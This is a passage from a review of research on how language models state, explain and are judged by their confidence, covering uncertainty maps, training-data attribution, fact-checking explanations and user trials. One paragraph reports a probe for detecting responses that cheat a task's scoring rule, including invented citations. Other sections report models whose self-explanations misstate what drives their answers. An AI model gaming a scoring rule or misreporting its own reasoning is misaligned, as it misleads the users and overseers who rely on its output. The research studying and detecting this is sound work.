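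The map shows the mix of doubts better than their amount, because the method rescales the four coordinates to a fixed overall length before comparing them. Coordinates of 0.02 and 0.01 for two categories, with zero for the others, therefore produce the same reading as 0.2 and 0.1. A token can be read as "mostly ambiguity" when there is hardly any doubt of any kind.

Braun and colleagues score a whole response by combining the four coordinates into an alignment score at the marker that ends the reasoning, then multiplying it by the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. They call the alignment score second-order and the entropy first-order. But the alignment score doesn't have to come from a separate evaluation of the answer, so it is second-order only in the looser sense that the model could put it into words.

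### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

On the four benchmarks in this study, which cover general knowledge, trivia, graduate-level questions and olympiad mathematics, the models' median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as their median right one. Length alone can therefore predict errors, and any score that grows with the number of tokens will appear to detect doubt even if it measures only length.

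To control for this, Braun and colleagues sorted each model's responses on each benchmark into ten groups by length, computed AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table shows AUROC for detecting wrong answers before and after this control.

| Score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.701 → 0.521 | 0.677 → 0.527 | 0.678 → 0.523 |
| Average entropy | 0.683 → 0.661 | 0.728 → 0.689 | 0.608 → 0.626 |
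| Alignment alone | 0.731 → 0.663 | 0.715 → 0.667 | 0.685 → 0.676 |
| Alignment × entropy | 0.732 → 0.684 | 0.743 → 0.710 | 0.657 → 0.683 |

With length controlled, the combined score beat the best competing method in each model by 0.019 to 0.047. Without the control, counting tokens did better than the combined score in Magistral (0.678 against 0.657). Hard questions need more reasoning, so length is partly a legitimate sign of difficulty. A developer who only wants to catch errors therefore has no reason to discard it, but the controlled figures are needed to understand what a score measures.

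The combined score needs no labelled answers, which seems to help it generalize to new material. A linear correctness probe trained on one benchmark had a higher length-controlled AUROC on that benchmark (0.72 to 0.77, averaged for each model), but only 0.59 to 0.64 on the others.

Braun and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by padding the reasoning. They took 24 easy questions, such as the colour of snow, and filled Gemma's reasoning with "1, 2, 3" and so on, up to 20,000 tokens, before the same answer. Scores that sum over tokens rose steadily, and scores that average over tokens fell towards the value for the counting tokens. The alignment score changed modestly and then levelled off. This result supports the alignment score, but gives less support to the combined score, whose other factor is an average entropy that the padding dilutes.

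### A cause or only a vocabulary

If the map shows "conflicting evidence" at some token, the model's state at that token leans towards states that tend to lead to words such as "contradictory". This isn't enough to conclude that the model doubted its answer because it had found conflicting evidence.

Braun and colleagues have evidence that the categories capture more than surface wording. For each category, they wrote twelve pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the problem was present, and kept words for doubt out of both versions. In one pair about two delivery vans, the ambiguous version said that "it" was three-quarters full, while the other said that "the morning van" was. They averaged the differences between Qwen's internal states on the two versions and used the lens to find the words closest to the result. Out of 248,320 vocabulary items, "ambiguous" ranked second for ambiguity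 and "controversial" ranked second for conflicting evidence. Random directions produced no interpretable words.

Counting uncertainty words in the reasoning was also a poor substitute for the map, with a length-controlled AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59. On the 77% of Gemma's responses whose reasoning contained none of these words, the combined score worked as well as it did across all responses.

The prompt pairs show that ambiguity in a prompt moves the state towards the vocabulary of ambiguity. A person reading the map has to infer the ambiguity from the vocabulary, but something else may have produced the same state. In the Hamlet answer, for example, a sentence about what Shakespeare left out is about missing information, so a model that was entirely sure of the sentence might produce the same reading. The average differences for ambiguity, conflicting evidence and incompleteness also had cosines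 of 0.51 to 0.65 with one another, so the method places at right angles categories that lie fairly close together in the model.

A side experiment by Braun and colleagues shows how a label can mislead. They used their method to build a direction that separates responses that cheat on a task's scoring rule from honest ones. It scored AUROCs above 0.9 on new examples, but the researchers conclude that it picks up absurdity and pretence. The words closest to it were "joke", "fake", "ironically" and "bizarre", and it worked worst on cheats that look like normal text, such as plausible invented citations. The experimenters also supplied the responses, so the models had not chosen to cheat.

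Steering gives some causal evidence. When Braun and colleagues added one of the four directions to Qwen's activations, either across the prompt or over 50 tokens of its reasoning, its output became hesitant, even on simple questions. They present individual examples but no success rates, and they didn't steer the other two models. The directions come from words for doubt, so adding them could just make those words more likely. Very different directions can also have the same effect on an output, so successful steering doesn't show that the added direction is the model's own representation of doubt.

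The researchers tested their emotion labels more strictly by using only Reddit comments that people had marked as negative. Among these, the direction for sadness identified the sad comments with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.43 for a general direction for negative feeling. An equivalent test for doubt would use questions that a model got wrong for known reasons, such as ambiguous wording or disagreement between sources, and check whether the matching category stood out. To show that a conflict between sources caused the doubt, an experimenter could then supply a fact that resolves it and see whether the reading and the model's stated confidence both change. The label would still not identify the conflicting claims, which an explanation written from the evidence could do.

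### Tracing confidence to training text

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) looks for the training examples that shape how a model states its confidence. Its method, TracVC, tests whether a stated confidence is influenced more by training texts about the subject of the question or by texts that merely contain talk of confidence. This requires public training data, so the researchers mainly used the OLMo models, whose developers publish it, along with versions of Llama 3.1 8B that have public post-training data. They tested 11 models in all, counting checkpoints from different stages of post-training, on five sets of factual questions.

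A model answers a question and then gives a probability between 0 and 1 that its answer is correct. Xia and colleagues search the training data separately for the ten examples that share the most distinctive words with the question and answer, and for the ten that best match the request for confidence and the number the model gave.

They then estimate how much each example influenced the output. A training step on an example $d$ moves the model in the direction that most quickly lowers its loss $\ell(d)$. If the gradient for $d$ points the same way as the gradient for the test conversation, learning from $d$ should also have made that conversation more likely. The influence score is the cosine between the two gradients:

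$$\psi(d) = \frac{\nabla \ell(d) \cdot \nabla \ell(q,a,p,c)}{\lVert \nabla \ell(d) \rVert\,\lVert \nabla \ell(q,a,p,c) \rVert}$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, $p$ the request for confidence and $c$ the stated confidence.

Ten examples of each kind give 100 comparisons per question. "Content groundness" is the number of comparisons that content examples win across all questions, divided by the number that confidence examples win. A value above 1 means that content has more influence.

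| Model | Pre-training data | Post-training data | Both | Both, without the stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

In the largest model, content examples won about 44% of the comparisons, compared with 59% and 54% in the smaller ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, and that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. The finding is evidence against the idea that larger models are automatically better grounded, but only one model had 13 billion parameters, so the results can't establish a trend with size.

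The last column raises a more serious concern, that the method may be tracing the surrounding text more than the stated confidence. Xia and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing the stated confidence from the test conversation and found almost the same ratios. They took this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the stated confidence contributes very little to the measure. The gradient covers the entire conversation, most of which is the question, the answer and the wording of the request. Computing the loss only on the tokens of the confidence number would be a better test.

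The result for the largest model also depends on how one summarises the influence scores. More than half of its single most influential examples came from the confidence-related pre-training texts, in line with its low ratio. But its ten content examples had a higher average influence than its ten confidence examples. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that influence estimates for single examples are noisy and may poorly predict the effect of retraining the model without them, so they use the ratio only for whole sets of questions.

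Searching by words also limits what the method can find. It could miss a passage about the birthplace of "the designer of the Analytical Engine" that never mentions Babbage. It would also miss the thousands of biographies of people who were born and educated in the same city, although a model could learn from these to guess a birthplace from a university. When looking for texts related to confidence, it could miss a forum reply that begins "I'm quite sure" but retrieve a statistics lesson on confidence intervals. The ratio therefore compares two small sets of word matches, and the texts that most shaped the model's confidence may be in neither.

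### Three explanations of the Babbage answer

In a hypothetical example, a model is asked where Babbage was born, with Cambridge, London, Bristol and Tokyo as the options. It reasons for a while, picks Cambridge and states 80% confidence. If all three methods could run on this model, they might produce the following explanations.

| Attributed to | Imagined finding | What the finding is about |
|---|---|---|
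| Input words | "Babbage" and "London" rank highest | How the credal width of Cambridge differs from its value on reference questions |
| Reasoning steps | The reading turns to conflicting evidence where the reasoning mentions both cities | Which words for doubt the internal state leans towards at that token |
| Training examples | Passages about Babbage at Cambridge outweigh examples of people stating probabilities | Which retrieved texts have gradients like that of the whole conversation |

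All three findings could be right. Together they suggest that training texts linked Babbage to both cities, that his name activated both links, and that the conflict between them left the classifier's probability undivided. But the findings would fit together almost as easily if one of them were wrong. Each explains a different quantity, so if the top-ranked word were "born" instead of "Babbage", the other two findings would not have to change.

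The training finding also differs in scale from the other two, because Xia and colleagues consider their ratio reliable only over many questions. None of the three findings explains the model's stated 80%. The width and the map concern doubt, which may have little effect on that number, and the gradients cover the whole conversation.

A researcher could check the explanations against one another if they all explained the same quantity, such as the logit gap between high and low confidence numbers with the answer fixed at Cambridge. The researcher could attribute that gap to the words of the question, then reset the conflicting-evidence coordinate to its value from a question without a conflict and measure the gap again. With a small model, the researcher could also repeat the training without the passages that link Babbage to Cambridge. If resetting the coordinate left the gap unchanged,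 the conflict might still be real, but it would not be part of the reason the model gave 80% as its confidence.

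## Explanations in words and the people who read them

Even if a model's 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, someone reading its answer about Babbage learns less from the number than they might think. Calibration means that 80% of all the answers given that confidence are correct, but the reader sees only one of them. Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability*, argue that this guarantee is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know which other answers it covers.

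### The group behind the number

Suppose a model gives each of 100 answers about birthplaces a confidence of 80%. In 75 cases the person became famous in the city of their birth, and the model gets 72 right. In the other 25 the person became famous somewhere else, and it gets only 8 right. The score is calibrated across all 100 answers, because 80 are right. But the model is right 96% of the time about people who became famous in the city of their birth, and 32% of the time about people who, like Babbage, became famous elsewhere.

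Torabian and Urner therefore want a score to be calibrated and accurate, and they also want the groups of cases that share a score to be few and to make sense to a person. A decision tree can meet both of these further conditions because it sorts cases by explicit questions, such as whether the person's career took place in one city. Having few groups isn't enough by itself, because many of the models that Cacioli analysed gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90 or more, and a reader can't tell what those answers have in common.

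Scores should also rise with the true probability. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability that the answer in case $x$ is right and $f(x)$ is its score, then for any two cases

$$\bigl(\eta(x_i)-\eta(x_j)\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\bigr) \ge 0$$

Without this property, comparing two calibrated scores can mislead. Suppose the same model gives 60% to answers about rivers and gets 60% of each kind right. A reader will trust the Babbage answer more than an answer about a river, even though the river answer is nearly twice as likely to be right. Torabian and Urner prove that a score equals the true probability in every case if and only if it is calibrated and strictly monotonic, meaning that a higher true probability always gets a higher score.

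That requirement is hard to meet for questions with settled answers. Cambridge is wrong, so its true probability is 0, while a right answer's is 1, and a strictly monotonic score would have to rank every right answer above every wrong one. Such a score would have an AUROC of 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. To judge a particular answer, a reader needs something besides the score, and a written explanation might provide it.

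### Putting doubt into words

Fact-checking is a good place to try explaining a model's doubt in words, because the reasons for doubt are often in passages of evidence that the reader can inspect. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method that generates an explanation of why a model is unsure of its verdict on a claim. For example, a model might be unsure whether Babbage was born in Cambridge if one passage says "born in London" and another says "a Cambridge man".

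The model gives probabilities to three verdicts (the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral), and the entropy of those probabilities is the measure of uncertainty. CLUE then takes the last-layer attention head that matters most to the verdict and records how strongly it links words between the claim and each passage, and between the two passages. A clustering algorithm groups the linked words into pairs of phrases, such as "born in Cambridge" and "born in London". GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

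CLUE puts the three most strongly linked pairs into a prompt and has the model give its verdict and explain how these agreements and conflicts affect its confidence. A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention as it writes. In 100 attention heads, this version multiplies the attention on every word outside the chosen phrases by 0.01 and then rescales the weights.

Readers can check a conflict that such an explanation names, which is an advantage over a bare percentage. But the conflict may not have caused the model's uncertainty. Attention weights show which words a head draws on but not what the model does with them, and GPT-4o, rather than the model being explained, determines whether two phrases conflict. The phrase "a Cambridge man" may have had no effect on the original model's uncertainty.

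*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the CLUE paper, distinguishes faithfulness (how closely an explanation reflects the model's computation) from plausibility (whether people find it understandable) and utility (whether it helps them do what they want to do). The CLUE experiments used automatic measures for faithfulness and people's responses for plausibility and utility.

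To measure faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input and recorded how much the entropy changed, in either direction. They also checked whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. Faithful explanations should more often mention the words that change the entropy a lot. The score is a correlation:

$$r = \frac{\overline{\Delta u}_{\text{mentioned}} - \overline{\Delta u}_{\text{not mentioned}}}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

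Here $\Delta u$ is the size of the change in entropy, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $p$ is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. The tests used 600 health claims from HealthVer and 600 claims from DRUID, which comes from fact-checking websites. In the baseline, the model was prompted to point out conflicting or supporting phrases but was not given any.

| Model and dataset | Baseline prompt | CLUE | CLUE with attention steering |
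|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo 2 13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo 2 13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

The baseline explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that had less effect. CLUE reversed this in all six cases, and four of the six correlations with steering were significant at the 1% level. The correlations are still very small. If explanations mention half of the inserted words, a correlation of 0.102 means that the mentioned words changed the entropy by only a fifth of a standard deviation more than the others. The test also ignores whether a word raised or lowered the model's certainty, so an explanation gets full credit for mentioning a word even if it gets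 the direction wrong.

The explanations only loosely matched the instructions. With steering, they mentioned 15% to 44% of the phrase pairs that CLUE supplied, and 20% to 77% of the pairs they mentioned were not among those supplied.

### What the raters preferred

Twelve people then ranked three explanations written by Qwen for each of 40 claims, one from the baseline and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation ranked first 73% of the time for helpfulness, 76% for lack of redundancy and 68% for overall quality. Sun and colleagues point out that these rates are about double the baseline's or higher.

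Two of the three explanations came from CLUE, and the published figures appear to add them together. If so, raters ranking at random would put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. The result for overall quality is almost exactly 67%, and the result for helpfulness is only six points higher. Sun and colleagues also report that both CLUE versions ranked above the baseline, so there may be a modest preference for CLUE, but agreement among the raters was moderate to low. The steered version scored higher on faithfulness, while the raters slightly preferred the unsteered one overall.

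### A model's account of its own reasons

A chat model will also give reasons for its confidence if asked. It might write that it is 80% sure the answer is Cambridge because Babbage studied there. An experimenter can treat this as a prediction that the model's confidence will fall if that reason is removed.

The test is simplest when the reason is in the prompt. The experimenter includes a passage about Babbage's studies, fixes the answer as Cambridge, and records the model's stated confidence and its reasons. Then they remove the passage and ask for the confidence again. They should also remove a passage that the model didn't cite. If confidence falls by 20 points without the cited passage and by 2 without the other, the model's explanation included something that affected its confidence. If the numbers are reversed, the explanation left out the main reason.

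Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, ran tests of this kind on answers from ten models that accept images. Eight were open-weight models of 2 to 35 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model saw only the plot summary or only the poster of a film and had to name its genres. It also had to state which genres it would name given both, and whether its input was sufficient. The researchers then supplied both inputs and compared the answers. The table gives medians across models and conditions.

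| Task | Share of answers the models predicted would change | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from a plot summary and a poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Maximum flow through a network, as text and as a picture | 0% | 34.4% |
| Whether a function is odd or even, as text and as a picture | 0% | 7.4% |

In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and condition, more answers changed than the models predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. In the last two tasks, the text and the picture contain the same information, so the correct answer stays the same, but a model that predicts no change is still wrong about its own behaviour.

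Some of the gap between predicted and actual change depends on the prompt's wording. The prompt described repeating the current answer as normal when the missing input would add nothing. Without that cue, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0% in the two models retested. But across all the alternative wordings, the actual change still exceeded the predicted change in 52 of 64 combinations. The scoring was strict, since a film answer counted as changed if even one genre differed, but a more lenient rule lowered the median actual change only to 62.9%.

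Javadov and colleagues describe the models' statements that an input was insufficient as precise but rare. On the film task, the models made such statements for a median of 11.6% of inputs, and the answer then changed 77.6% of the time. Since 70.1% of answers changed anyway, these statements were of little use in predicting whether an answer would change. They were much more useful on the driving questions, where the median rate of change after such a statement was 100%, against a background rate of 28.7%.

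In the driving task, people had also marked which camera view contained the evidence for each answer. When a model's account credited only one set of views, that set contained the evidence 97.3% of the time. When the researchers instead worked out from the model's behaviour which set was enough to reproduce its answer, that set contained the evidence 86.9% of the time. The accounts therefore matched the location of the evidence more closely than the models' behaviour did. An account like that can sound sensible but give the reason a careful person would have had, rather than the model's own.

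*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar problem when models propose edits to a text that would change their own decision. Asking for a rationale first made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence people had picked out, but they changed the decision less often. Larger models were better at finding edits that changed the decision.

Self-explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a second model can predict a model's behaviour better after reading its explanation. In pooled results from 18 models, explanations improved prediction at high, medium and low stated confidence. They helped more when stated confidence was high, even though that confidence did not predict whether the answer was correct. This pattern was consistent in leading commercial models but not in smaller open-weight ones.

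### Testing reasons for confidence

These experiments concern reasons for an answer. No study seems to have directly tested reasons for a confidence score by removing the cited reason and measuring the score again. Podolak and Verma come fairly close with DeepSeek-R1-32B. They gave the model's chain of reasoning to a separate reader model, which produced very similar confidence scores from the text alone. They suggest that the stated score may just summarise the alternatives that came up during the reasoning.

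The text therefore contains enough to reproduce the score, but the reader model's score might depend on the alternatives or only on phrases like "I'm fairly sure". To separate the two, an experimenter could delete the phrases and keep the alternatives, or the reverse. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to make this sort of edit, removing particular kinds of text. Removing only the intended text is hard. When the researchers checked 100 chains that should have lost their expressions of doubt and certainty, 9 still contained some or had changed in other ways.

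The real cause of a model's confidence may also be something that no explanation would mention. Kumaran doesn't settle which cues a model uses, but suggests equivalents of fluency, ease of generation or the strength of a matched pattern. If Cambridge scored 80% because the model could easily generate it after Babbage's name, removing a passage about his studies might not change the score, and the model's stated reason would be false even though the fact it cited was true.

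### What readers take from an answer

People who use a chatbot usually see no score and have to judge an answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well they do this. The study's 301 participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

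The models' confidence, computed from token probabilities, separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

In a second experiment, the explanations opened with wording such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" and varied in length. Participants trusted explanations more when the wording was more certain. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase about certainty.

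Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matches the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings from cases where the two happened to agree. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, the answers participants chose themselves were no more accurate.

One likely reason is that doubting an answer doesn't reveal the right one. Participants accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, but the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. Better estimates could still help someone who can look the answer up or skip the question.

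The matched wording also depended on the researchers telling the models how sure to sound. In *MetaFaith* (2025), models without special instructions often wrote decisively even when very uncertain, and their wording matched their internal confidence no better than a random level of decisiveness would. Asking them to express uncertainty helped only partly. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that training a model to reason does not by itself fix this mismatch.

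### Helpful ratings and better decisions

Two trials from 2026 measured what people did with uncertainty information as well as how they felt about it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

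None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was 65.7% without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it. Shaded words made people agree with the model about six percentage points more often, whether its answer was right or wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but people also checked less, clicking a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%.

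Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested CLUE's explanations on 208 people. They showed participants eight claims, each with a verdict and a certainty score from Qwen2.5 14B, and let them open the evidence. One group also got CLUE's account of the uncertainty, another got an ordinary explanation of the verdict, and the third got only a sentence repeating the verdict and score. For each claim, participants chose to use the prediction or do more research.

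| | Score only | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| Used the prediction when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than the score alone, but the differences in how often they used the predictions were not statistically significant. The gap between how often people used right and wrong predictions was 39 points when the uncertainty was explained and 37 with the score alone. The trial was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so it may have missed a small one. The clearest change in behaviour was that people given an explanation opened less of the evidence. Some also found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

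Warren and colleagues' design made it hard for any account of uncertainty to improve decisions, because they balanced the claims so that high certainty was as common for wrong predictions as for right ones. Participants used high-certainty predictions more often (63% against 47%), but this couldn't help them because the certainty score was unrelated to correctness. An explanation could still have helped by pointing to a flaw in how the model used the evidence, and some participants reported spotting errors that way. Villavicencio and colleagues also balanced their questions by correctness and uncertainty, so their scores may have been similarly uninformative.

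Uncertainty information can improve decisions in other settings. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people made better decisions with a classifier's uncertainty than with its prediction alone, and another in which explaining the prediction did not improve people's accuracy. A trial to test whether explaining the uncertainty helps more than giving the number alone would need claims for which the model's certainty is a useful guide to whether they are true.
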